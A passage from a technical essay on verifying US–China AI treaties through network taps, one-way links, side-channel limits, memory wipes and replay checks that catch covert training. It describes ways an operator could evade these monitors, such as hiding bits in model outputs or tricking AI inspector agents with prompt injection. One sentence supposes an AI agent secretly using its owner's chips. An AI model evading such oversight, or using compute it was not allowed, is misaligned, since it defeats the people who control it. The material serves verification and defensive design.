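Confidentiality rules also offer some protection. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, and inspectors under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the draft also requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, for verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. The technical body may have reviewed a company's training code and data, so its files could be extremely valuable to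 a rival. Scher and colleagues understandably want each power to be able to draw its own conclusions, but a prover would be right to object to this clause. An information barrier that reported only pass or fail would reveal much less to the rival.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China were far from accepting inspectors in late 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel lets officials warn each other quickly, but it gives neither side a right to enter the other's data centres.

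Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and sketch a six-stage path towards it. The second stage includes secure communication channels and confidential annual reports on the most capable AI systems and on the location and capacity of the data centres behind them. The two states would test methods for checking chip use in the third stage, and full inspections would begin in the fourth.

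## Network taps between parties that trust neither's hardware

Foreign inspectors can't certify a rival's AI chips, but they can find and guard the cables that connect them. Rival states might therefore use network taps to monitor the traffic instead of the chips, since chips in a guarded building are of little use unless data can reach them and results can leave. The basic technology is ordinary; according to Cankaya, Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its stock exchange network.

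Tapping is harder under a treaty because the verifier's tap sits in the prover's building. The prover fears the tap will leak secrets, and the verifier fears the prover will tamper with it. Cankaya's design is meant to address both fears without any chip that both sides have to trust.

### One request, from prompt to verdict

Suppose the 20,000-chip data centre operates under an agreement that allows only approved models. Cankaya would divide it into isolated groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, each large enough to run a big model. The chips in a group communicate freely with each other, but the group's only connection to the outside is a fibre-optic link with a tap on it. Recording a user's request takes five steps:

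1. The request arrives over the fibre, the servers run the model, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap receives all this as one stream of bytes, mixed with other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands.
2. The tap cuts the stream into groups of network packets and hashes each group without interpreting the contents. Its circuits are fixed, so it has no software for anyone to hack.
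3. The hashes leave on a separate fibre, which splits so that both sides receive the same signal. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each side notes for itself when a hash arrived.
4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The prover stores the traffic and writes a *manifest*, which states which hashes belong to which request.

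Weeks later, the verifier may pick one of these hashes at random. The check takes place in a sealed room at the prover's site, the *auditing environment*:

1. The verifier sends its challenge into the room over a one-way link.
2. The prover loads the bytes behind the hash, the matching part of the manifest, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Several computers, each belonging to a different party, reassemble the request, check the bytes against the hash and replay the answer.
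4. The computers check the request against the agreement. They might ask whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answer helps with something the agreement forbids.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides get a copy. When nothing is wrong, the verdict can consist of just the hash that the verifier asked about.

The check can also end early. If the prover can't produce bytes that match the hash, it has failed. If the replay gives a different answer, the cause could be a false manifest, undeclared work or a technical fault, so the parties investigate. If the computers' results differ from one another, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

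The manifest is only the prover's claim, but the verifier can safely use it to choose what to check, because the replay will expose a false entry. Without a manifest, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a whole file.

This is far more evidence than a verifier needs to count operations. Cankaya wants it because an operation count would not reveal an approved model doing forbidden work, which he considers the hardest violation to detect. The verifier can also repeat old checks on the stored records with better software, so a cheater has to deceive future software too.

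### Glass instead of a trusted chip

Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. This adds no circuits, and Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He therefore limits the parts that both sides must inspect to ones without logic.

The most important component is the *optical splitter*, which in its simplest form is glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. An inspector can check it under a microscope. If a closer inspection would destroy the splitter, either party can replace it at short notice and take the original to a laboratory.

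A one-way link, or *data diode*, is nearly as simple. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover can add splitters to confirm that no light travels backward.

These parts let each side check the other's electronics from outside. The tap handles the prover's secrets, but any given traffic has only one correct hash. The tap could therefore leak a secret through its output only by sending a wrong hash, which the prover would notice.

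The tap could still send the right hashes while hiding a message in the timing or other properties of the light. The prover therefore puts its own forwarding device on the line, which reads the hashes and sends them on in a new light signal on its own schedule. The verifier can't trust this device not to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the tap for comparison.

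| Part | Who supplies it | What the other side fears | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | Verifier | It sends secrets along with the hashes | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Forwarding device | Prover | It changes or drops hashes | The tap compares what went in with what came out, and missing hashes are obvious |
| Sender of challenges | Verifier | Secrets travel back along the link | The receiving end has no laser |
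| Checking computers | Prover, verifier and a third party | One of them leaks data or gives a false verdict | Nothing leaves unless their outputs match |
| Fast chips for replay | Anyone | They report a match without doing the work | They never receive the answer they have to reproduce |

The last row deals with a conflict between speed and security. Replaying a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex to trust, but comparing two results takes only a very simple computer. In Cankaya's design, a simple trusted computer sends the prompt to a powerful untrusted chip but withholds the logged answer. The chip has to compute the answer itself, and the trusted computer then compares the result with the log. This works only if the answer can't reach the chip another way, such as hidden in the code the prover supplies. The prover should therefore have to commit to its code and weights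 before it serves the request.

Comparing computers is also less reliable the more they have in common. If all three contain the same flawed component, one attack could make them all give the same false verdict. Cankaya therefore wants them to come from separate supply chains and share little code.

A device can still leak one bit by failing on purpose, since the other side sees whether it produced a result. The parties would agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The number has to be small in the auditing environment, where the verifier's programmable computers work on weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter there. But the room that houses this environment may hold only three racks, so the prover can guard it much more closely than the rest of the site.

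### A gateway for the whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. Its "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the connection between the data centre and the outside world, typically just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet. The device hashes the traffic and removes places where the prover could hide messages from the later checks.

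Network packet headers contain addresses, serial numbers and other technical values. Some of these values are arbitrary, and a server could use them to encode a message, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them instead, so the two sides produce them jointly. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, and they reveal their numbers only after both have committed. The gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. The result is random as long as one side picked at random. For example, if the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101.

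The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If replay has to tolerate rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can carry about 0.1 hidden bits. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

$$2\times10^{5}\times 2{,}000\times 0.1 = 4\times 10^{7}\text{ bits per second}.$$

At that rate, an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate uses the tolerance that Rinberg and colleagues measured, which implied that extraction would take 200 days at a laboratory sending 1,000 gigabytes a day. The larger cluster writes more than 70 times as much. The estimate is a worst case because it assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the attacker controls every answer. The second assumption is realistic here because the suspected attacker owns the data centre.

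Even the 20,000-chip data centre could leak the model in about 23 days. Exact replay would nearly eliminate this leakage, so it matters more between rival states than within a laboratory.

A streaming service typically wraps each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the 20,000 chips would send up to 8 gigabytes a second. Recording all of it would take up to about 690 terabytes of storage a day. Much of this data is repeated packaging, which compresses well, and Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

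The gateway doesn't limit what users can type, so the prover can hide instructions to its own servers in ordinary prompts. The hashes fix the record of what arrived, but checking that record may not reveal the hidden instructions.

### Three ways to recompute an answer

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* limits output that permitted work can't explain. Its "interlock" commits to the traffic in encrypted form, so the verifier's device doesn't handle readable text, unlike the Oxford gateway, which normally does. The verifier later picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well.

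The verifier can use information theory to measure the unexplained part in bits. A token that the permitted computation predicts with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of new information. If $p$ is 99.9%, that is 0.0014 bits, so a 500-token answer of such tokens can hide less than one bit. A single token with a predicted probability of one in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. Honest noise counts toward the total, so the verifier doesn't have to decide whether each deviation is innocent.

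The paper proposes three ways to do the recomputation without giving the verifier the prover's secrets. Their risks depend mostly on who owns the computer and who controls the physical space around it.

| Who recomputes | What the prover risks | What the verifier risks |
|---|---|---|
| The prover, in the verifier's enclosure | Hidden sensors in the enclosure pick up secrets | The prover's computer repeats a stored answer instead of computing it |
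| The verifier, in the prover's enclosure | The verifier's computer stores or transmits the secrets it works on | The prover tampers with the computer, its inputs or its verdict |
| The prover, with a zero-knowledge proof | A flaw in the proof system reveals secrets | A flaw in the proof system lets a false claim pass |

In the first arrangement, the verifier's walls stop anyone outside from feeding the right answer to the prover's computer. The prover keeps its secrets on its own machine but has to accept walls that it didn't build. In the second, the secrets enter a machine that the prover didn't build, so that machine can probably never leave the site intact. Cankaya's auditing environment combines features of both, since it is on the prover's site and contains computers from each side.

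A false verdict on one output does limited harm if the verifier checks thousands of others, but nobody can take back leaked weights. The prover therefore has more to lose than the verifier does when a verifier-controlled device handles the prover's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for such a device, but they take far more computation than ordinary replay.

### What a slow leak can carry

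Taps are only useful if nearly all communication goes through them. Machines also give off radio waves, sound and other signals, and no enclosure blocks these completely. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) therefore proposes to limit such leaks instead of eliminating them. The basis is a formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, for the highest rate $C$ at which a channel can carry information:

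$$C=B\log_2(1+\text{SNR}).$$

$B$ is the range of frequencies available, and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The rate falls as the signal weakens, but it reaches zero only when there is no signal. Limiting a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second requires the signal to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

MIRI would tolerate a few kilobits per second. The table shows how long different secrets would take to leak at such rates.

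| Secret | Size | At 1 kilobit per second | At 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion 8-bit parameters | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 51 years |
| Model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters | 70 gigabytes | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| Small set of weights added by fine-tuning | 100 megabytes | 9 days | 2 days |
| Long technical report | 1 megabyte | 2.2 hours | 27 minutes |
| Algorithmic idea | 1 kilobyte | 8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

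The limit therefore protects large models well but does little to protect ideas. It would also prevent anyone from secretly using chips at several sites for ordinary large-scale training, which needs constant heavy communication. MIRI considers such rates "borderline useless" for secretly running a model across sites. That seems right for serving many users, but 1 kilobit per second is still about 60 tokens a second, which would be enough for a few officials to use a forbidden model or for researchers to collect the results of secret experiments.

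The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to the whole data centre or to each group of chips inside it. If the data centre has 50 groups of 400 chips, and each group can leak 1 kilobit per second past the outer wall, together they could send out the trillion-parameter model in about five years instead of 250.

MIRI expects the defences to cost less than 1% as much as the cluster they protect. The estimate comes from a three-week research sprint, so it is more a reason to build a test site than evidence that the limit is achievable.

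### Hidden work that stays inside

Taps limit what leaves the chips but not what the chips compute, so an operator could train a forbidden model and keep it in the data centre, or send out only a few findings. Cankaya and colleagues say that detecting this requires separate checks on how busy the chips were.

One such check, also proposed for training transcripts, compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. The operator can respond by exaggerating the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

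- Claim that a job ran more often than it did.
- Declare a program that contains useless calculations, and leave them out when running it.
- Declare answers from a large model that a cheaper computation can predict.

They think the useless calculations would be the hardest to deal with. If a tenth of the declared work in the 20,000-chip data centre were padding, 2,000 chips would be free for something else. At $10^{15}$ operations a second each, those chips could reach the $10^{24}$ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about six days.

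In Cankaya's optional second check, the verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable times. A machine that has secretly used the space for a hidden model must fetch the data from elsewhere to answer correctly. Fetching it from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with roughly 0.1 microseconds for reading local memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

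The same method can wipe a machine completely, which takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. If wipes were regular, a hidden training run would have to finish between two wipes or start again, because its weights are too large to smuggle out and back in under the limit on leaks. After each wipe, the operator could reload declared models through the tap, which would record them.

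### If the prover stops hiding

A verifier can rely on small samples and tolerate slow leaks only against a covert prover. Cankaya argues that the verifier can keep adding layers of detection until cheating isn't worth the risk to such a prover.

An openly malicious prover can cut the fibres and dismiss the guards. The verifier would notice almost at once, because the hashes would stop, but the taps can't switch off the chips. The prover would also keep all its models, including any trained in secret. The limit on leaks would no longer matter, because the prover could carry the disks out. Other states would have to act quickly, because the site can pass the EU's threshold in six days.

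A prover that doesn't mind suspicion could also cause repeated faults until most checks end in dispute, while still claiming to cooperate. The agreed limit on faults helps only if exceeding it has consequences.

The design also assumes that the verifier is covert, meaning that it won't cheat if it expects to be caught. But a state might decide that a rival's best model is worth the collapse of the agreement and use its devices for a single large theft. The prover's forwarding devices and guards would still impede the theft, but the threat of exposure would no longer deter the state.

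Deterrence may be even less effective against an AI agent that uses its owner's chips without permission, since the agent may not care about a treaty. Random checks can still find the unauthorized work, and the owner would then have to explain computation it hadn't known about.

### Faults that look like cheating

Hardware in large clusters fails often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. From this, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 hardware failures a day for 200,000 chips, which would be about 10 a day for 20,000. The verifier sees a failure as an answer that stops partway, and the prover could fake one at a point it chooses. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, choosing where to stop can convey at most 13 bits.

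Counting failures limits this leak but doesn't stop it. If real failures happen independently, an honest data centre of this size would have about 290 a month, and in most months the count would be within 35 of that. Five faked failures a day would add 150 a month, which would be noticeable, but one a day would add only 30, which the verifier could easily mistake for chance. At that rate, 13 bits a day, a one-kilobyte idea would take 20 months to leak. The verifier also needs to know how often an honest data centre's hardware fails, and Meta's figure comes from training, not from a service answering users.

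A prover can also excuse missing evidence by saying that the disk with the challenged records broke. Cankaya's rule that missing records count as a failed check is strict but fair, since an honest prover can keep extra copies. It would be unreasonable to be as strict about every failed replay, because a software update or an unrecorded setting could have caused the failure.

When two computers get different results from the same replay, an older method can show which one is wrong. *Verde* (2025) applies it to AI programs. Both computers commit to their intermediate results, and a referee compares those from the halfway point. If they match, the error is in the second half, and if not, in the first. Repeating this halving locates the first step where the computers differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a computation of a million steps. The referee reruns only that step, so it can be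 a slow and simple machine.

Having a referee identify which computer was wrong would suit the auditing environment, but both sides would have to accept the referee's answer, and honest computers would have to produce identical results. Investigators would still have to determine whether somebody had sabotaged the computer that was wrong.

### AI inspectors and false alarms

Checking a model against an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether an answer helps with, say, a covert influence campaign takes judgment. The system would have to screen too many answers for people to read, so Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents". He cites a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude uses records such as a chip's power use and temperature to judge whether the chip was training a model or answering users. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files but can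 output only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can reveal.

Such inspectors will make mistakes. Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 answers a day, one in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the inspector catches every violation but also flags 1% of innocent answers. The inspector would raise about 33 alarms a day, of which three would be real. After months, investigators might stop taking alarms seriously, and a prover could keep its violations rare enough that the real alarms are hard to pick out from the false ones. The prover might also insert text into the records that tricks the inspector (*prompt injection*).

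An alarm from an AI inspector should therefore lead to more checks before any accusation. The verifier could draw another 100 answers from the same user or the same hour. This would distinguish repeated violations from most random errors, but an inspector that consistently misclassifies some harmless kind of work would flag it again.

Because nothing leaves the auditing environment unless the separate computers agree, a guilty prover could program its own computer to find every answer compliant. A violation would then appear as a disagreement, which a fault could also cause. The parties could instead agree on one inspector model in advance and have every computer run it with identical settings, so that any difference could only come from an error or tampering. But the prover could then practise against the same inspector in private. The shared inspector still seems the better choice for the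 first screening, with human investigators from both sides examining the cases it flags.

### Training at more than one site

The design fits inference best, because prompts and answers contain little data relative to the computation involved. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Cankaya would either draw the monitored perimeter around the whole cluster or tap the internal links and record random samples, since capturing everything would be too expensive.

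The first option doesn't work if training covers several data centres, because the corrections then have to cross the perimeter. If all the sites are monitored, the verifier could require that whatever leaves one site arrives unchanged at another, and check this by comparing hashes. The prover would still have to store or reproduce an enormous amount of traffic for later challenges. Sampling would reduce this burden, as long as the prover couldn't predict which link the verifier would record next.

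A hidden site is a bigger problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that reinforcement learning needs little communication, because much of the work is generating and scoring attempts at a task. A developer could do that work on the 95% of its chips under verification and secretly calculate the updates on the other 5%. If the 20,000 chips were the monitored 95%, the secret site would need only about 1,050, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small.

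The taps would make this harder. The developer would have to keep uploading new versions of the model to the monitored servers, and the attempts those servers sent out wouldn't match any declared model if the verifier replayed them. However, the servers could instead run an approved model and send its answers to the secret site as training data for a different model. Every answer would then pass replay, so an inspector would have to recognise from the content that somebody was collecting training data. That may be difficult when the same tasks also have legitimate uses.

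### Parts that nobody has built

The design combines familiar parts, but nobody has tested the combination. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have used a reprogrammable network switch to clean packet headers at such speeds. Someone could secretly reprogram the switch, so a treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which does not exist.

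Cankaya hasn't settled how to install the taps securely, or how to power the auditing environment without creating another way for information to leak. The verifier's tap also needs an alarm that the prover can't block or fake, for cases where it finds that the prover's forwarding device has changed a hash. The cost is uncertain too, because his estimate assumes that a data centre's total traffic is at most about 100 times its traffic with users, and he lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question.

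Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $60 million and $6 million. A first demonstration would cost much less. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build one in a few months from a single inference server, a gateway and a checking server. Security specialists could then try to get a message past the gateway without the checking server detecting it.

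## Data centres restricted to inference

Cankaya's taps are meant to show what every request did. A less demanding agreement could require only that the operator run finished models and not train new ones. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains such a rule. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. As *total research transparency would be nice* explains, Plan A is essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that neither has to cut corners on safety for fear that the other will race ahead.

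The prover is again a state that may tamper with anything inside its own machines. The verifier can inspect and guard the cables between those machines. Some of Plan A's checks need only this physical access. Others replay computations, and these depend heavily on whether the verifier may read the program.

The checks only need to make training inefficient, not impossible, because some chips will escape monitoring anyway. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that only 0.1% of the world's AI computing would be unmonitored. In that case, making training on the monitored chips 1,000 times less efficient would leave them, all together, about as useful to a cheater as the hidden ones, and slowing them further would achieve little. If 5% were hidden, a 20-fold slowdown would have the same effect.

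### Cutting the links between racks

Racks training one model together must average their gradients before each new step, whereas a rack running inference mostly receives prompts and sends answers. AI data centres usually have separate networks for these two kinds of traffic. The *back-end network* links the racks to each other at very high speed, and the *front-end network* connects them to the outside.

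Plan A would physically remove the back-end network. An inspector can confirm that the cables are gone without seeing any weights or code. But the front-end network is often fast enough to carry gradients too, so the verifier also has to cap the traffic on each rack's remaining link. For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient with one byte per weight takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabytes per second, sending it takes

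$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{7}}=10^{5}\text{ seconds},$$

or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, exchanging gradients after every step would make training about 10,000 times slower.

Proposals for the cap differ widely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its figure on Google, which processed 480 trillion tokens a month in late 2025 and had computing power equal to about 3 million H100 chips. At 100 chips per rack, that is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 20 to 25 kilobytes, per rack per second. The article therefore suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes per second.

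*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification company Lucid Computing, estimates that a modern rack of 72 chips could process at most 5 to 6 megabytes per second of incoming text, or 30 to 60 if users send many images. It recommends a cap of 125 megabytes per second, 1,250 times the cap in the other proposal. A cap close to the average would slow down busy racks, and both video generation and agents that watch a screen need far more bandwidth than text does.

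Scher and Thiergart considered other ways to tell training from inference. Looking for jobs that use thousands of chips works poorly between states, because a government is in effect a single customer and can break a large job into small ones. A more interesting idea is to let data flow only forward, from the chips with a model's early layers to those with its later layers, since training also has to send corrections back. This would probably need custom network equipment, and they say it is unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

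### Training that rarely communicates

The 10,000-fold slowdown assumes that racks exchange gradients at every step. In newer methods such as DiLoCo, each rack trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the racks exchange and average only the net changes in their weights. SparseLoCo compresses these updates by sending only the largest changes. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained this way. Its machines exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each update was 146 times smaller than it would have been at 32 bits per weight.

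The same figures give a rough estimate for a trillion-parameter model:

1. At 32 bits per weight, an update would be 4 terabytes. Compressed 146 times, it is about 27 gigabytes.
2. Thirty steps of ten seconds each take five minutes.
3. At 10 megabytes per second, sending the update takes 46 minutes. A cycle therefore takes 51 minutes instead of five, and training is about ten times slower.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other caps. It assumes that a rack stops calculating while it sends.

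| Speed of each rack's link | Time to send a full gradient (1 terabyte) | Time to send a compressed update (27 gigabytes) | Slowdown with compressed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes per second (typical of links between racks) | 2.5 seconds | 0.07 seconds | None |
| 125 megabytes per second | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 10 times |
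| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 3.2 days | About 900 times |

Only the strictest cap comes near the thousandfold target. The other caps might be even weaker, because a rack could compute and send data at the same time and might need fewer exchanges. Lucid Computing says 100 to 500 steps between exchanges is normal for this family of methods. With 300 steps instead of 30, the 10-megabyte cap would hardly slow training.

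However, nobody has shown that these methods work at the largest scale. Covenant-72B used 20 copies of the model, while a large data centre would need thousands. It reportedly performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, but without a matching model trained in the ordinary way, it is unclear how much the compression reduced its quality. The best controlled comparison used 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model and much milder compression. The calculation also leaves out the updates a rack has to receive. If each rack sends a different selection of changes, the combined update could be several times larger than any single rack's update.

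*Beyond Training* (2026) claims that low-communication methods can make each site's computing and bandwidth use indistinguishable from non-AI work. This claim seems too strong for a rack under a tight bandwidth cap. In the 10 MB/s example, the link would be full 90% of the time, while an honest rack answering users would rarely keep it full for hours. The operator could hide the difference by sending meaningless traffic from every rack, but replay could expose that traffic.

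Lucid Computing's design relies on memory as well as bandwidth. It divides the data centre into *pods*, each just big enough to serve the largest permitted model. A model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters, would have to be split across at least 16 pods for training, and these would have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token. A router that assigns each request to a random pod makes this harder, since a message meant for one particular pod usually ends up at another. The brief estimates the slowdown as at least

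$$I=\frac{\tau\times 2(S-1)\times b}{f\times\beta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of tokens a pod could train on per second without the cap (12,000), and $S$ is the number of pods that share the model (16). Each token therefore crosses $2\times 15=30$ boundaries on its way forward and back, and each crossing transfers $b=8{,}000$ bytes after compression. The router finds a suitable pod with probability $f=1/16$, and $\beta$ is the cap of 125 million bytes per second. The result is about 370.

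This estimate comes from an AI research tool, and nobody has tested the design yet, though the company plans a trial on a partner's cluster. If the operator assigns pods to routers and can group suitable ones behind the same router, $f$ rises to nearly 1 and the slowdown could fall to about 25. The brief therefore recommends that the verifier control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly.

The bigger limitation is that the design deters only the training of models larger than those in service. At 8 bytes per parameter, a pod with 30.5 terabytes of fast memory can train a model with up to 3.8 trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model therefore fits, and the 1.7-fold slowdown in the table applies. Random routing also helps little, because every pod needs the same combined update. Lucid Computing says that training within a single pod is outside the design's scope and proposes replay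 as the next phase.

### Wiping the memory

A cap limits how much a rack can receive, but the rack could still accumulate training progress for months. Plan A would therefore add regular wipes, which Cankaya also considers. After a wipe, the operator could reload approved models over a fast link, but a model being trained in secret would have to be reloaded over the capped link.

At 10 megabytes per second and one byte per weight, uploading a trillion-parameter model again takes 28 hours, so a daily wipe would erase it before the upload finished. The 146-fold compression wouldn't help much, because although each update changes a small share of the weights, after thousands of updates nearly all of them differ from the approved model. Storing each weight in four bits would cut the upload to 14 hours and leave ten hours a day for training, so a cautious verifier would want several wipes a day.

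Computer scientists have studied proofs of erasure for small devices since 2010, when Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software method, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). The proof works like Cankaya's memory check, except that the random data must fill the whole memory and the verifier sets a deadline for each reply.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has made a first attempt to do this on AI hardware. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that sending 500 terabytes of random data to a rack would take two to three hours over an ordinary 400-gigabit link. The firm therefore has the machine generate the data itself from a short seed. This creates a new way to cheat, because a machine could keep only the seed and calculate each answer when the verifier asks. To prevent this, each entry depends on several earlier ones:

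$$L(n)=H\big(n, L(p_1),\dots,L(p_k)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the earlier entries. A machine that has thrown an entry away must recompute a long chain to get it back. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, and built chains that need at least 65,536.

Long chains take time to build. In one test calculation, the processor had to compute more than 2,000 hashes for every entry it kept, and filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller, separate sections made this much faster. Amodo projects, from measurements on a server with H200 chips, that filling one compute tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

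With the disks, the projected time rises to about 24 hours. This figure is extrapolated from a test of a single one-terabyte drive, not a whole rack. Amodo filled the drive in 95 minutes, and its speed dropped from an advertised 4,000 megabytes per second to an average of about 160 once its fast cache was full. At the same rate, 15 terabytes take about 24 hours. Amodo notes that writing to several drives at once could be much faster.

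The amount of memory that would survive a wipe is less certain. Amodo expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte, which holds the stripped-down operating system that performs the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 2 gigabytes of working memory, the method erased more than 1,900 megabytes. However, solid-state drives also contain spare capacity that the computer normally can't address, and a state could reprogram its drives to use it. One estimate puts this capacity at about 110 terabytes for a full rack. At 12 bytes per parameter, that would hold everything needed to resume training nine trillion-parameter models.

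The obvious remedy is to keep the drives outside the racks, where the verifier can monitor the data passing between them. This would also bring the time back to about 43 minutes. Amodo leaves this arrangement for future work, along with the question of how to wipe network switches, which also have memory.

A machine could also get the missing data from a neighbour. According to the earlier survey of erasure methods, all software methods up to 2019 assumed the device had no outside help. That year, Trujillo-Rasua proposed measuring the reply time precisely enough to show that the answer came from the device itself. Amodo's deadline is too long for that, since another server in the same building can reply within microseconds. The verifier would have to disconnect each rack during the wipe, or wipe everything the rack can reach at the same time.

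*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, which looks stricter than its own numbers require for the case it considers. In that case, a cheater divides a model into independent 3-gigabyte parts and sends one to each rack, which takes about eight hours at 100 kilobytes per second. A wipe every six hours would be enough to stop this. If each wipe took 43 minutes, wiping would take up about 11% of the operator's computing time. Much smaller parts would require more frequent wipes, but nobody seems to have shown that a leading model can be divided so finely.

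### Replay that lets the verifier read the code

Caps and wipes slow training but don't show what the chips computed. To check that, Plan A adds taps that record and hash each rack's traffic, and a server that replays a random sample of it. The verifier learns most if it owns the replay server, because it can then be sure which program ran, with which weights, and whether that program turns the recorded input into the recorded output.

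The verifier still has to decide whether the program is training a model. Plan A makes this easy by allowing only inference programs and weights from an approved list. Without such a list, somebody would have to judge unfamiliar code, which the operator may have written to conceal its purpose. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can correctly decide such questions about the behaviour of every program. An agreement could avoid this problem by permitting only programs of a simple form, such as a fixed sequence of operations without open-ended loops, and accepting that this rule will reject some harmless programs.

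A fairly small server is enough to check the operator's computations. If it has 1% of the data centre's computing power and works a tenth as efficiently as the operator's machines, because it has to imitate their chips, it can replay one computation in 1,000. An operator that runs 3,000 forbidden computations then has a 95% chance of being caught in at least one. If the largest computation allowed is a million-token request to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, each takes at most about $2\times10^{17}$ operations. All 3,000 together come to at most $6\times10^{20}$, less than a thousandth of the strict threshold of $10^{24}$ in MIRI's draft treaty.

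The drawback is that a machine built by a rival handles the operator's weights, code and users' conversations. Shielding can protect a large model's weights, but not secrets as short as an algorithmic idea. Plan A's default version avoids part of this problem because the two countries are expected to share much of their research anyway. A state that wants to keep its methods secret would find this form of replay hard to accept. Cankaya proposes running the replay on computers from both sides and cross-checking the results, but the verifier's computers would still process the secrets.

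Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is working on a pilot version of replay.

### Replay on the prover's own machines

If the replay server belongs to the prover, the secrets stay on hardware the prover trusts. But the verifier can no longer tell which program the server runs, and the prover can make it report anything. The verifier can still check that the hashes of the server's input and output match the recorded traffic. It can also measure the size of the input and output, and set an upper limit on how much computation the server did by counting its chips and timing how long they ran.

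Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, argue that this is enough to rule out the training of leading models. The prover first commits to a fixed copy of its weights and code. Its work counts as *compartmentalised* if all the traffic can be divided into pairs of one input and one output that meet three conditions:

- The input is no larger than a set number of bytes.
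- The output is no larger than a set number of bytes.
- The fixed copy can produce the output from that input alone, with no more than a set number of operations.

Ordinary inference meets these conditions because an answer depends only on the model and the conversation so far. Training doesn't, because each step builds on all the steps before it. The replay server must have no memory of earlier work, so it would probably need to be wiped before each test. Otherwise, it could use results from a previous training step without anyone seeing them arrive.

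Suppose the limits allow a request of a million tokens, which is 2 megabytes of input at two bytes per token. The table compares this request with a training run on a trillion tokens. Developers now use 30 to 100 times as many tokens to train a large model. $N$ is the number of parameters.

| | One request of a million tokens | Training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text needed to reproduce the result | 2 megabytes | 2 terabytes | 1 million |
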